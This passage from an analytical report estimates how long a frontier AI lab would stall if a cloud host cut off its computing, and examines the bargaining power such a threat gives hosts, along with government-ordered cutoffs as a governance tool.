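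Both Parler and Unit 8200 lost service because of how they used it, and both had some warning from the press or from their host's complaints. A lab might get the same kind of warning after an incident with one of its models. Unit 8200 made good use of its warning because it mainly needed disk space, and Amazon has plenty. A lab that started on the day of the first bad headline could also save its data, but it would not be able to get a new cluster in seven weeks.

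### Outages at the hosts

An outage cuts customers off from a host that wants to restore service. It shows which services can continue without that host for a few hours. The table lists four large outages from 2025.

| Date | What failed | Duration | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Google Cloud, in most of the world | About 3 hours for most services, over 7 for the last | Some OpenAI users could not log in |
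| October 20 | Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia | About 15 hours | Perplexity, an AI search engine, went down; Claude stayed up |
| October 29 | The part of Microsoft's Azure that directs web traffic | About 8 hours | Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot |
| November 18 | Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites | About 3 hours for the worst part, nearly 6 in all | Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude |

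The clearest comparison is between Perplexity and Claude. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed Amazon's failure for his company's outage, while CNBC said Claude stayed online because Anthropic uses several hosts. This is evidence for Anthropic's approach, but it was an easy test. The failure began in a single region, and Anthropic's main Amazon site is elsewhere, in Indiana, so Claude may have kept many of its Amazon chips. If Amazon had withdrawn everything, Google's chips would have had to handle the full load.

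On December 26, 2024, when OpenAI still depended mostly on Microsoft, a power failure at one of its cloud provider's data centers disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers for several hours. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but it said afterwards that switching to them required manual work by the provider. A lab in that position would be stuck after a cutoff even if its data was safe, because it would need help from the company that had cut it off.

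The Cloudflare failure took down ChatGPT and Claude together, although they ran on different hosts' chips, because both companies passed their web traffic through Cloudflare. The models were still running, but users could not reach them. A lab can therefore have three hosts and still depend on one company for a small service such as web traffic, logins or records of where everything is stored. It could replace most such services in hours or days if it knew about them in advance. Outages are useful partly because they reveal these dependencies while the host is still trying to help.

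No lab is known to have lost much training in any of the four failures. Even a run that stopped for all 15 hours of the October outage could have resumed from its last checkpoint on the same chips.

### Training, and a possible first test

These cases give reasonable evidence of how quickly a cutoff can take effect. Anthropic's two models stopped within hours of a decision, and Parler's host gave it barely more than a day. The cases also give some evidence of how quickly ordinary software can return. Parler was back after five weeks, and the move in the Israeli case seems to have lost no time. No customer in these cases had to find hundreds of thousands of accelerators or resume a large training run on someone else's cluster, so estimates for those steps still rest on porting experiments, market data and construction records.

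A new US rule may soon produce a closer case. Many Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia because they can't freely import them. On November 16, 2026, the US government announced restrictions on overseas data centers that rent large amounts of this computing power to companies based in China, effective three days later, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms*. Hosts have 90 days to apply for a license and show that they have no restricted customers. If the period runs from November 19, it ends on February 17, 2027.

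The hosts were under some pressure before that deadline. Chip sellers have reportedly told them that they could lose access to Nvidia's chips if they rent even part of their capacity to Chinese firms. Nvidia had earlier set the limit at half. Nvidia has also stopped server shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. Banks have held back about $500 million of credit from Aolani, a Singapore company with a deal to supply ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. One cloud executive said that nobody knew how to apply for the license.

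By late November, there were no reports of a host cutting off a Chinese customer. If one does, the customer will face many of the same problems as an American lab: a deadline of about three months, data to move, and few other hosts that may legally rent it the same chips. ByteDance has its own data centers in China, so it would lose only part of its computing. Other customers could use the chips it gave up, and sellers are already looking for new buyers for processors meant for ByteDance's hosts and similar companies.

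## How long a cutoff would stall a lab in the lead

Nobody has observed how much research a frontier lab would lose in a cutoff, so the loss has to be estimated from how quickly the lab gets computing back and how much slower it works in the meantime. The earlier evidence gives rough dates for the recovery. The estimates range from about a week of lost research to more than nine months, depending mainly on how many hosts the lab had and whether it is willing to turn customers away. Leads at the frontier often last less than two months, so a cutoff could be a minor setback or could end the lab's lead.

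### From lost chips to lost months

Let c(t) be the computing a lab has t months after the cutoff, as a share of what it had before. Suppose its research speed varies as c to the power a. The stall then adds up the speed lost at each moment until the lab is back at full capacity:

Stall = ∫ (1 − c(t)^a) dt

The result is in months of work at the lab's former speed.

The exponent a measures how strongly research speed depends on computing power. If a is 1, a lab with half its chips works at half speed. If a is 0.5, it works at 71 percent of full speed, because its researchers partly make up for the missing chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. If a were 0, losing chips would not slow research.

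Suppose the lost host supplied 40 percent of a lab's computing. The lab runs at 60 percent of its original capacity for three months, replaces half of what it lost and runs at 80 percent for three more, and then returns to full capacity.

| Period | Computing left | Months lost if a = 1 | Months lost if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | 60% | 3 × 0.40 = 1.2 | 3 × 0.23 = 0.7 |
| Months 4 to 6 | 80% | 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.11 = 0.3 |
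| Stall | | 1.8 | 1.0 |

If the host had given 90 days' notice and the lab had found replacements at the same pace, the old chips would have kept running for the first three months. The stall would then have been 0.6 months, or 0.3 months if a is 0.5.

### How much research speed depends on computing

Most research relevant to a cutoff comes from a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding it up on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute, argued in 2025 that a shortage of computing would probably not stop them early on, partly because they could learn a lot from small experiments. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill raised the opposite possibility, that ideas are of little use until someone tests them on many chips. A cutoff would remove chips rather than add researchers, but its effect also depends on how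 well research labor can replace computing.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well computing and staff can replace each other, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If the labs responded by using far more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for good substitutes and 0 if neither input can replace the other.

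Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity depended on what they counted as the input. It was 2.58 when they used raw computing power, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they used the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a lab could run. Cheaper chips did not let labs run more of these experiments, because frontier models grew as well.

These two results imply different values of a. The next table assumes that computing was two thirds of research spending before the cutoff.

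| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 60% of computing | Research speed with 10% of computing | Equivalent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 72% | 32% | 0.63 for the smaller cut, 0.50 for the larger |
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 1 |

Neither result is firm, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and counted staff who don't do research. They also assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab in every year spent a third as much computing on research as on training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the second result in particular.

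*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler way to estimate *a*. If a lab spends its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of its research effort to each input equals that input's share of the budget. This is because a lab that got more from an extra dollar of chips than from an extra dollar of salary would keep moving money into chips until the returns were equal. The paper cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Computing would then account for most of the other two thirds, which puts *a* at no more than about 0.67.

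Some research effort also duplicates other effort, so doubling the effort produces less than twice the progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with a second exponent, below 1, on research effort as a whole. An assumed value of 0.75 for that exponent gives *a* = 0.75 × 0.67, or about 0.5.

Budget shares describe small changes that a lab makes by choice. After a sudden loss of computing, researchers might sit idle until someone redesigns their experiments, which would push *a* towards 1. But the lab would also cancel its least useful experiments first, which would push *a* down. For a lab that loses less than half its computing, 0.5 to 0.7 seems the most plausible range in late 2026. The examples use 0.5, the low end of that range, and 1, a reasonable upper limit.

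Labs could measure *a* much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the computing power and the same staff. An average answer of 1.4 times would put *a* near 0.5. Anthropic may already have a good idea of its own value. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, studied Anthropic's internal data and found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Even the full analysis would describe a lab that was gaining chips quickly, not one that had just lost 40 percent of them.

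### Three kinds of lab

The next table applies the formula to three labs. All the schedules are assumptions based on the earlier evidence. The ranges in brackets show how long the stall would last if everything took half or twice as long.

| Lab | Assumed computing after the cutoff | Stall if a = 1, months | Stall if a = 0.5, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several hosts, loses one that supplied 40% | 60% for 3 months, 80% for 3 | 1.8 (0.9–3.6) | 1.0 (0.5–2.0) |
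| One host, with chips that only the host supplies | None for 1 month, 20% for 2, 50% for 3, 80% for 3 | 4.7 (2.4–9.4) | 3.3 (1.7–6.6) |
| Leases its own chips, loses a building that held 20% | 80% for 6 months | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 0.6 (0.3–1.3) |

The first schedule is optimistic for a lab as large as Anthropic. Forty percent of 3.5 gigawatts is 1.4 gigawatts, which the lab could replace with a little over 1 gigawatt of newer chips. To get those chips in six months, it would need about 10 percent of the world's new capacity. With 5 percent, it would need about a year, and the stall would be at the top of the range.

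The second lab is smaller, with 1 gigawatt in total. Nine months matches the middle estimate for replacing that much at 5 percent of new capacity. It is also similar to the schedule Anthropic announced in April 2026 for a new agreement with Amazon, a willing host, which would bring "meaningful compute" within three months and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year. The month without any computing is a guess at how long the lab would need to find a host and get its models running on unfamiliar chips. Its engineers could port most of the training software while they waited for chips.

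The third lab resembles what Anthropic may become once deliveries under its Direct plan begin in 2027. If a landlord shuts it out, the lab still has its chip lease and software that runs on those chips, so it only needs another building. The construction records suggest that bringing a partly or fully finished hall into use takes two to ten months. The lab also has to remove the racks and truck them to the new hall, and the schedule assumes the landlord lets the lab collect them.

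Leasing chips helps this lab less than spreading them over several buildings does. If the lost building had held 40 percent of the lab's computing instead of 20, the stall would be 2.4 months, or 1.4 if a is 0.5. That is longer than the middle estimate for the first lab, which owns no chips but can rent some of its replacements within three months.

The formula compares a lab with its former size, but a frontier lab's rivals keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose the first lab had planned to grow at that rate. It loses 40 of its 100 units and never replaces them, but still receives everything it had ordered elsewhere. It would be back to 100 units after about three and a half months, but after six months it would have 142 units instead of the planned 182. Compared with its plan, it would lose 2.8 months of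 research in the first year, or 1.5 months if a is 0.5. These losses are about 50% larger than those in the table, and they are more relevant for a lab trying to stay ahead.

A cutoff can also make the lab's next model smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as effective each year, for a combined yearly gain of 12- to 15-fold. At that rate, a final training run with 60 percent of the planned computing would produce a model roughly two and a half months behind the one planned. The lab can avoid this by giving the final run all the computing it was due and cutting experiments instead. That would be easy if final runs still take only about a tenth of research computing, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, provided the remaining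 chips form a large enough cluster and the software runs on them.

The lab might also lose a training run already under way. Anthropic warns investors that training runs can take weeks or months and may fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A lab that lost its only recent checkpoint, or could not resume the run on other chips, would have to repeat work, which would lengthen the stall.

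### Turning customers away

A lab can protect its research by moving it onto the chips that serve its customers. Downing estimates from Anthropic's prospectus that serving customers took at most 27 percent of the $8.95 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, which leaves about 7 percent unassigned.

Suppose the first lab divides its 100 units the same way and treats the unassigned 7 units as available for research. It loses 40 units and stops serving customers. The remaining 60 cover 91 percent of its former research computing. After three months it has 80 units, enough to restore research fully and serve about half its customers. The stall falls from 1.8 months to about eight days. If *a* is 0.5, it falls from one month to about four days.

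A lab like Anthropic would lose about $17 billion in revenue in the first three months of a cutoff and $8 billion in the next three, based on Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It could survive this, since Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The estimate assumes that revenue falls in proportion to computing capacity, but a lab would turn away free users and its least profitable customers first, so the first chips it freed would cost it much less than the last.

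Some customers would never come back. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reported that outages drove some business clients to competitors when Anthropic was short of computing power in spring 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that when Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. A complete three-month shutdown would do far more damage. The lab would also find it harder to raise money, because investors value it on its expected revenue.

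Dropping customers makes sense mainly when no replacement chips are for sale. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on computing for customers brought in at least $6.70 of revenue. By the earlier estimate, a lab buying replacement chips in a hurry would pay nearly three times the usual long-term price, so it would still do better to buy them than to give up customers.

Turning customers away helps only if the lab's research software runs on the chips this frees and enough of those chips are in large clusters.

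### How long leads last

According to Epoch AI, the median stay at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, is about seven weeks. A cutoff halfway through such a stay would leave the lab about three and a half weeks before a rival passed it. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the frontier.

The first lab's stall of 1.0 to 1.8 months is about as long as a full seven-week lead. The third lab would keep some of its lead. The second lab would lose first place even in the fast case, and its stall of 3.3 to 4.7 months would leave it roughly level with models that its customers could download for free. If the first lab turned its customers away and its stall shrank to about a week, it would probably stay ahead.

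Seven weeks may understate a lab's real lead. Epoch AI can only rank models it can test, and labs have stronger unreleased ones. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when unreleased models are included. But rivals have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

The lost chips may also speed up a rival. Suppose the host has its own lab, as large as the leader was before the cutoff, and immediately gives it the 40 units. With 140 units, the rival works 1.4 times as fast if a is 1, and gains 2.4 extra months of progress over six months. If a is 0.5, it works 1.18 times as fast and gains 1.1 months. Including the leader's own stall, the rival catches up by 4.2 months in the first case and 2.1 in the second, both of which exceed a typical lead. Of Anthropic's main hosts, Google fits this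 case best, since it has a frontier lab whose software already runs on the TPUs that Anthropic rents. A host without a strong lab of its own would probably rent the chips out, and its new customers might not be Anthropic's closest rivals.

### A cutoff during a takeoff

A takeoff may already have begun in a mild form. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The uncertainty range is wide, at about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the definition requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed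 much, and that AI doing the research must plausibly be one of the reasons. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already met this definition.

Cunningham and colleagues find less acceleration. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own, without more chips or people, if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since the first coding agents, but is rising.

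During a takeoff, a lab would lose more progress for each month of delay. Suppose research speed doubles every six months because each lab's own models keep getting better at research. Without a cutoff, the first lab would do 8.7 months' worth of work in the next six months, measured at its starting speed. With a cutoff, it would do 5.4 months' worth, or 6.8 if a is 0.5. It would therefore lose 3.3 or 1.9 months of work, nearly twice as much as without the acceleration.

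This alone would not change who is ahead. A slower lab improves its models later and so speeds up later, but it still reaches each level of capability 1.8 months late, or 1.0 if a is 0.5. A rival following the same path seven weeks behind still catches up only if the stall is longer than seven weeks. But being behind is now a bigger disadvantage, because a rival two months ahead would work about 26 percent faster, and the gap would widen every month in absolute terms.

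AI agents would also port software faster, but this would help the second lab little because it would have few chips to run the software on. If agents cut its first month without computing to two weeks and it then ran at 20 percent until the end of the third month, it would gain 0.1 months, or 0.2 if a is 0.5. Faster porting helps more when a lab already has chips elsewhere and needs to move an interrupted training run onto them.

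The agents also need chips. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. A cutoff would therefore stop the agents' research work as well as the lab's experiments.

Whitfill and Wu treat the number of AI researchers as proportional to the computing available to run them. If AI does nearly all the research, a lab that loses 40 percent of its chips loses 40 percent of its researchers and 40 percent of its experiments. Total research effort then falls by 40 percent in both of their models, whether or not researchers and experiments are good substitutes. The value of *a* approaches 1, or 0.75 if duplicated work is as common as assumed above. At 0.75, the first lab would stall for 1.4 months.

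Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic's human researchers would keep working after a cutoff, though with fewer agents to help them.

Building data centers and getting power to them would probably speed up much less than software development. AI might help design a data center or plan its construction, but it can't do much to shorten the wait for an electrical transformer or a grid connection. Replacement chips could even take longer to find, because every lab would get more research out of each chip and be less willing to give any up. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that AI would far surpass people within a year if the acceleration compounds. If that happened, a lab that needed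 nine months to replace its chips would be short of computing power for most of that period.

### Whether the lead survives

A cutoff would most likely end the lead of a lab with one host, since even the fast case would delay it by slightly more than its seven-week lead. A lab with several hosts could also lose its lead if the lost host keeps the chips for its own models, or if replacements take a year. If a is 1 and replacements take a year, the lab would reach each new level of capability 3.6 months late and fall two months behind its rival. It couldn't count on overtaking the rival later in a takeoff, because the rival's better models would by then be doing research faster.

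The damage would be much smaller if the lab's other hosts had suitable chips and the lab put research ahead of customers. The stall could then last about a week, short enough for the lab to keep its lead even if the cutoff came halfway through a typical stay at the top. A lab that believed it was in a takeoff would have a strong reason to prioritize research, since a few months of revenue would matter little compared with being first. Ninety days' notice would also help, as would a lead in unreleased models.

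For a lab like Anthropic, the second outcome seems somewhat more likely if the lost host has no strong lab of its own and supplied at most 40 percent of Anthropic's computing. The main doubt is whether the remaining chips could take over its research, because Anthropic doesn't disclose which jobs run at which host. If the host were Google, Anthropic would need much more than a seven-week lead to stay in front, because one of its closest rivals would gain the chips it lost.

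## When a threatened cutoff gives the host bargaining power

A host may be able to profit from threatening a cutoff without carrying it out. If losing its host would delay a lab by several months, the lab might pay the host more, or give it early access to models, to avoid the cutoff. Whether the threat works depends on what each side would lose and whether the lab believes the host would go through with it.

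### Hold-up and switching costs

In a hold-up, one party to a deal waits until the other has made investments that are worth much less elsewhere, and then demands better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press owner who installs a press for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs, while the next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can cut the payment to just above $3,500, taking almost $2,000 a day from the owner, who has no better offer.

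The owner can also demand better terms from the publisher by threatening to remove the press, since a newspaper that can't quickly find another would lose heavily. Klein and colleagues point out that this threat is credible even if removing the press is illegal and a court might forbid it, because even a short stoppage does a lot of damage. They suggest that this is why newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, usually don't.

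A lab in a close race resembles the newspaper. It has tuned its kernels for the host's chips and stored its data in the host's buildings, and much of that work would lose its value if the lab left. But the host may also have made investments that would lose value if the lab left. Few customers other than Anthropic have software that runs on Trainium at scale, so Amazon would struggle to find another tenant for Project Rainier.

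Several hosts compete for a lab before it signs a contract, but afterwards it may depend on one. The economist Oliver Williamson made this change central to his account of contracts. The lab's switching cost, meaning everything it would lose by changing host, then determines how much worse the terms can get before it leaves. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's 2007 survey of research on lock-in describes how sellers offer new customers bargains and charge them more once they are locked in. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Vipra and Myers West argued that large cloud companies have strong incentives to tie customers to their own systems. A lab that accepts a discount for adopting a host's own chip may therefore pay more when it renews its contract.

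The theory explains when a hold-up is possible but not how often companies attempt one. Its standard example is the alleged hold-up of the carmaker General Motors by its supplier Fisher Body, which Klein (1988) revisited in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*. Other economists, including Ronald Coase, have since disputed that Fisher ever held General Motors up.

### What a threat is worth

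The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that the outcome of a negotiation depends on what each side would get if the talks failed. In 1953 he extended the theory to let both sides choose threats first. If they can settle in money and share the benefit of an agreement equally, the result is:

Payment to the host = (lab's loss from the cutoff − host's loss from the cutoff) ÷ 2

Suppose a cutoff would cost the lab $80 billion and the host $20 billion. Avoiding it saves them $100 billion, or $50 billion each if they split the saving equally. The host would have lost $20 billion in a cutoff, so its $50 billion share leaves it $30 billion ahead, and the lab pays it that $30 billion. The host gains nothing by threatening a cutoff if it would lose more than the lab.

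Nash assumed that both sides must carry out their threats if they don't agree. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), examined what happens when they can choose not to. A threat that would hurt the person making it is hard to believe, so that person may try to remove the option of backing down. SpaceX could nearly do this by giving its 90 days' notice. The lab would then lose the chips unless the two companies agreed on new terms within that time.

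The lab also has to believe that the host will stop threatening a cutoff once its demand is met. If the host can return with another demand next quarter, the lab has less reason to meet the first one and more reason to start moving.

### A lab with one host and a lab with four

In this invented example, two labs each spend $3 billion a month on computing. One rents everything from a single host, and the other rents equal shares from four. Each month of stalled work costs either lab $20 billion, a little over 1 percent of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic listed, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The assumed stalls, four months for the first lab and one month for the second, are in line with the earlier estimates.

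| Billions of dollars | Lab with one host | Lab with four hosts, threatened by one |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's loss from the stall | 80 | 20 |
| Damages the host pays the lab | 12 | 3 |
| **Lab's loss after damages** | **68** | **17** |
| Host's lost rent during two empty months | 6 | 1.5 |
| Damages the host pays the lab | 12 | 3 |
| Fall in the value of the host's 10 percent stake in the lab | 8 | 2 |
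| Business the host loses from other customers | 20 | 20 |
| **Host's total loss** | **46** | **26.5** |
| **Payment the threat could win** | **11** | **None** |

A host that supplies all the lab's chips could obtain $11 billion by threatening a cutoff. A host that supplies only a quarter of them would lose $9.5 billion more than the lab if it carried out the threat, so the lab can refuse. This result depends mainly on the host's losses from alarming its other customers, who are assumed to react to any cutoff, whether the lab rented all its chips from the host or only a quarter.

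Whether the threat works also depends on how much a month of research is worth. With the other assumptions unchanged, it works against the first lab once a month is worth about $14 billion, and against the second once a month is worth about $31 billion. Spreading the work over four hosts therefore roughly doubles how much a month must be worth for the threat to work. In a takeoff, a month might well be worth more than either amount.

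### Four premises

The argument that a host has power over a leading lab needs four premises:

1. The lab would lose a great deal in a cutoff.
2. The host would lose less.
3. The lab knows this.
4. Nobody can stop the host in time.

The lab's loss is clearly large if it has one host. A lab with several could limit the stall to about a week by turning customers away, but it might lose them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If customers left after a cutoff, Anthropic would still owe its other hosts their minimum payments. Customers can also switch quickly. By mid-June 2026, less than four months after its break with Anthropic, the Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune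 (2026).

The lab can't see how badly the host needs the rent, and the host can't see which of the lab's jobs run where, so either could misjudge which of them would lose more from a cutoff. A host that overestimated its power might start a cutoff that hurt both. A lab can reduce this risk by rehearsing the loss of a host and telling its hosts the result. A host could show its power with a brief outage that it calls maintenance.

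Courts are unlikely to act fast enough. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled contracts to supply uranium in the 1970s and was still in litigation almost three years later. The US government could move faster. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize national defense contracts, and a president who considered a lab vital might use it to keep the lab's chips running. But a lab in a dispute with the government could hardly count on this. Other hosts could also weaken the threat by offering replacement chips, though they had few to spare in late 2026.

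### What the host would lose

Anthropic's hosts have a lot of revenue at stake, with commitments from Anthropic to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft totaling at least $389.9 billion in October 2026, according to Kahn. While chips are scarce, a host that cut Anthropic off could limit its losses by renting the chips to someone else or using them itself, as SpaceX has told regulators it could. In a glut, the host would lose far more. Ken Griffin, head of the investment firm Citadel, has warned that rental prices go into "freefall" once there is too much capacity, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*.

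Two of the hosts, Amazon and Google, also own large stakes in Anthropic. Lichtenberg values Amazon's 14.6 percent at about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 percent at about $147 billion, based on the listing price. If a cutoff lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $16 billion and Google about $15 billion. Amazon's loss would be larger counting its convertible notes, which could bring its stake to 23.6 percent. SpaceX was not among the seven companies that bought shares in the private placement alongside the listing.

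Amazon and Google have a strong financial interest in Anthropic's success, but their shares carry no votes, so they can't use them to direct the company. This makes their control of the chips Anthropic uses a more important source of influence.

Damages are probably a smaller restraint, since contracts often cap them and a host that gives proper notice owes none. The risk of losing other customers' trust matters more. If customers with 5 percent of Google Cloud's backlog of more than $460 billion went elsewhere, Google would lose more than $23 billion in revenue over several years. Klein and colleagues regard the fear of losing future business as one of the main reasons companies keep their promises. That fear restrains a host less in a shortage, when unhappy customers have nowhere to go. A host could also tell its other customers that the lab was a special case.

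A host that cuts off a lab also loses the lab's future models, but how much this hurts the host depends on the contract. BCLP notes that Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and can build it into its own products. Those rights exclude some research, but Microsoft could use them to keep selling OpenAI's existing models after a dispute. Amazon has no comparable rights to Claude.

All of these losses could be small compared with the value of controlling a decisive lead. If one lab's AI came to do most AI research, the company that controlled it might gain a lasting advantage over every competitor. Anthropic has told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this kind of self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Google's shares in Anthropic are worth about 4 percent of the market value of its parent company, Alphabet, based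 on the mid-November figure of $3.49 trillion in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. A cutoff that raised Alphabet's own value by a little more than 4 percent would make up for losing the entire stake.

But a host that ends a lab's lead by cutting it off doesn't necessarily take over that lead. Google might, because it has a strong lab that could use the chips. SpaceX also has a lab, though a weaker one. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, the main winner would probably be OpenAI or Google. Amazon would do better to demand access to Anthropic's best models, and for that it needs Anthropic to stay ahead.

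A host can also have so much to gain from a cutoff that it would rather carry it out than bargain. In the four-host example, a host that expected to gain more than $43.5 billion by taking the lead would gain more from the cutoff than it and the lab together would lose. The lab would then be unwilling to pay enough to persuade the host to keep supplying it, and would need other protection, such as chips the host does not control.

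### Pressure short of a cutoff

A host can put pressure on a lab without switching anything off. The table compares three milder measures with a full cutoff by a host that supplies 40 percent of a lab's computing. The stalls are calculated with the earlier formula, and the 10 percent figures are assumptions.

| Measure | Cost to the lab | Explanation the host could give |
|---|---|---|
| Full cutoff | 1.0 to 1.8 months of research | A security incident, a breach or a notice clause |
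| Late delivery that leaves the lab 10 percent short for a year | 0.6 to 1.2 months | Delays in power, construction or chips |
| Worse chips that cut the lab's useful computing by 10 percent for a year | 0.6 to 1.2 months | A shortage of the newest chips |
| A 10 percent price rise at SpaceX's full rate | $3.7 billion a year | Higher costs or strong demand |

A year of mild shortage can therefore reduce the lab's research by about two thirds as much as losing its largest host would. The price rise would be about $930 million a quarter, nearly as much as the $974 million operating profit that Rijo reports for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026.

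These measures are also safer for the host because the lab would struggle to prove the host's motive. In the printing-press example, Klein and colleagues imagine an owner who claims that the machine has broken down or become expensive to maintain, which is hard to disprove in court. Data centers are often late for ordinary reasons, and hosts were already rationing chips in 2026. But if the lab notices the gradual pressure, it has time to find another host.

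Anthropic warned investors that its hosts might favor their own products in pricing, placement, integration or access to capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also warned that they might put other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested", Lichtenberg reports. No source describes a host deliberately doing either to Anthropic.

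Hosts can also pressure a lab through its sales. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. A host could raise the fee or promote its own model more heavily. It would lose some income, but it could start with a small change and see how the lab reacted.

### Hosts acting together or on government orders

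If all four hosts in the example acted together, the second lab would be as exposed as the first. The hosts would also worry less about losing other customers, who would have few alternatives. But each host would be tempted to keep supplying the lab, which would pay a very high price for the last chips available. An agreement between competitors to refuse a customer could also break antitrust law. Even without an agreement, hosts might all drop a lab at the same time if they feared the same scandal, as Parler's suppliers did.

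A government could coordinate hosts more easily. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that hosts help governments regulate AI in four ways: securing AI systems, keeping records for regulators, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules against violators. As enforcers, hosts could restrict or end a customer's access to chips. The paper also argues for international cooperation and recognizes that oversight could expose customers' confidential data.

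A host would lose much less by cutting off a lab if the government ordered it to. American contract law generally excuses a company from performing when a valid order prevents it, so the host would probably owe no damages. Its other customers would blame the government, and it might lose its own government contracts if it refused. Having four hosts would help the lab little if the order covered all of them. The lab would also have to negotiate with the government, since the hosts could no longer settle the dispute. In the clash over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, the hosts avoided this position by reading the order narrowly.

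The proposal has a good argument behind it, since cutting off a lab's computing might be one of the few ways to quickly stop it from releasing something dangerous. But officials could use the same power to punish a lab or extract favors. Requiring published rules and a hearing before a cutoff, with an exception for emergencies, would help prevent such abuse. The law could also forbid hosts from cutting off a lab for commercial advantage, which would make private threats less credible.

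When Gina Raimondo was commerce secretary, ChinaTalk noted that American hosts had no official responsibility for how customers used their services. The government has since tightened its rules, with its November 2026 restrictions on overseas hosts that serve Chinese companies. Constitutional law may limit what it can require at home. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) raises Fourth and First Amendment objections to forcing hosts to hand over customers' data, though these apply more to surveillance than to a refusal to supply chips.

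### Extra hosts as insurance

A lab that adds hosts pays regularly to limit a rare loss, as with insurance. It needs engineers to maintain several versions of its software, has to store extra copies of its data, and must accept some chips that run less efficiently. Klein and colleagues wrote that the publisher might likewise pay for standby presses it would not otherwise want. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson, quoted by Mint, doubts that using several kinds of chip is worthwhile for smaller companies.

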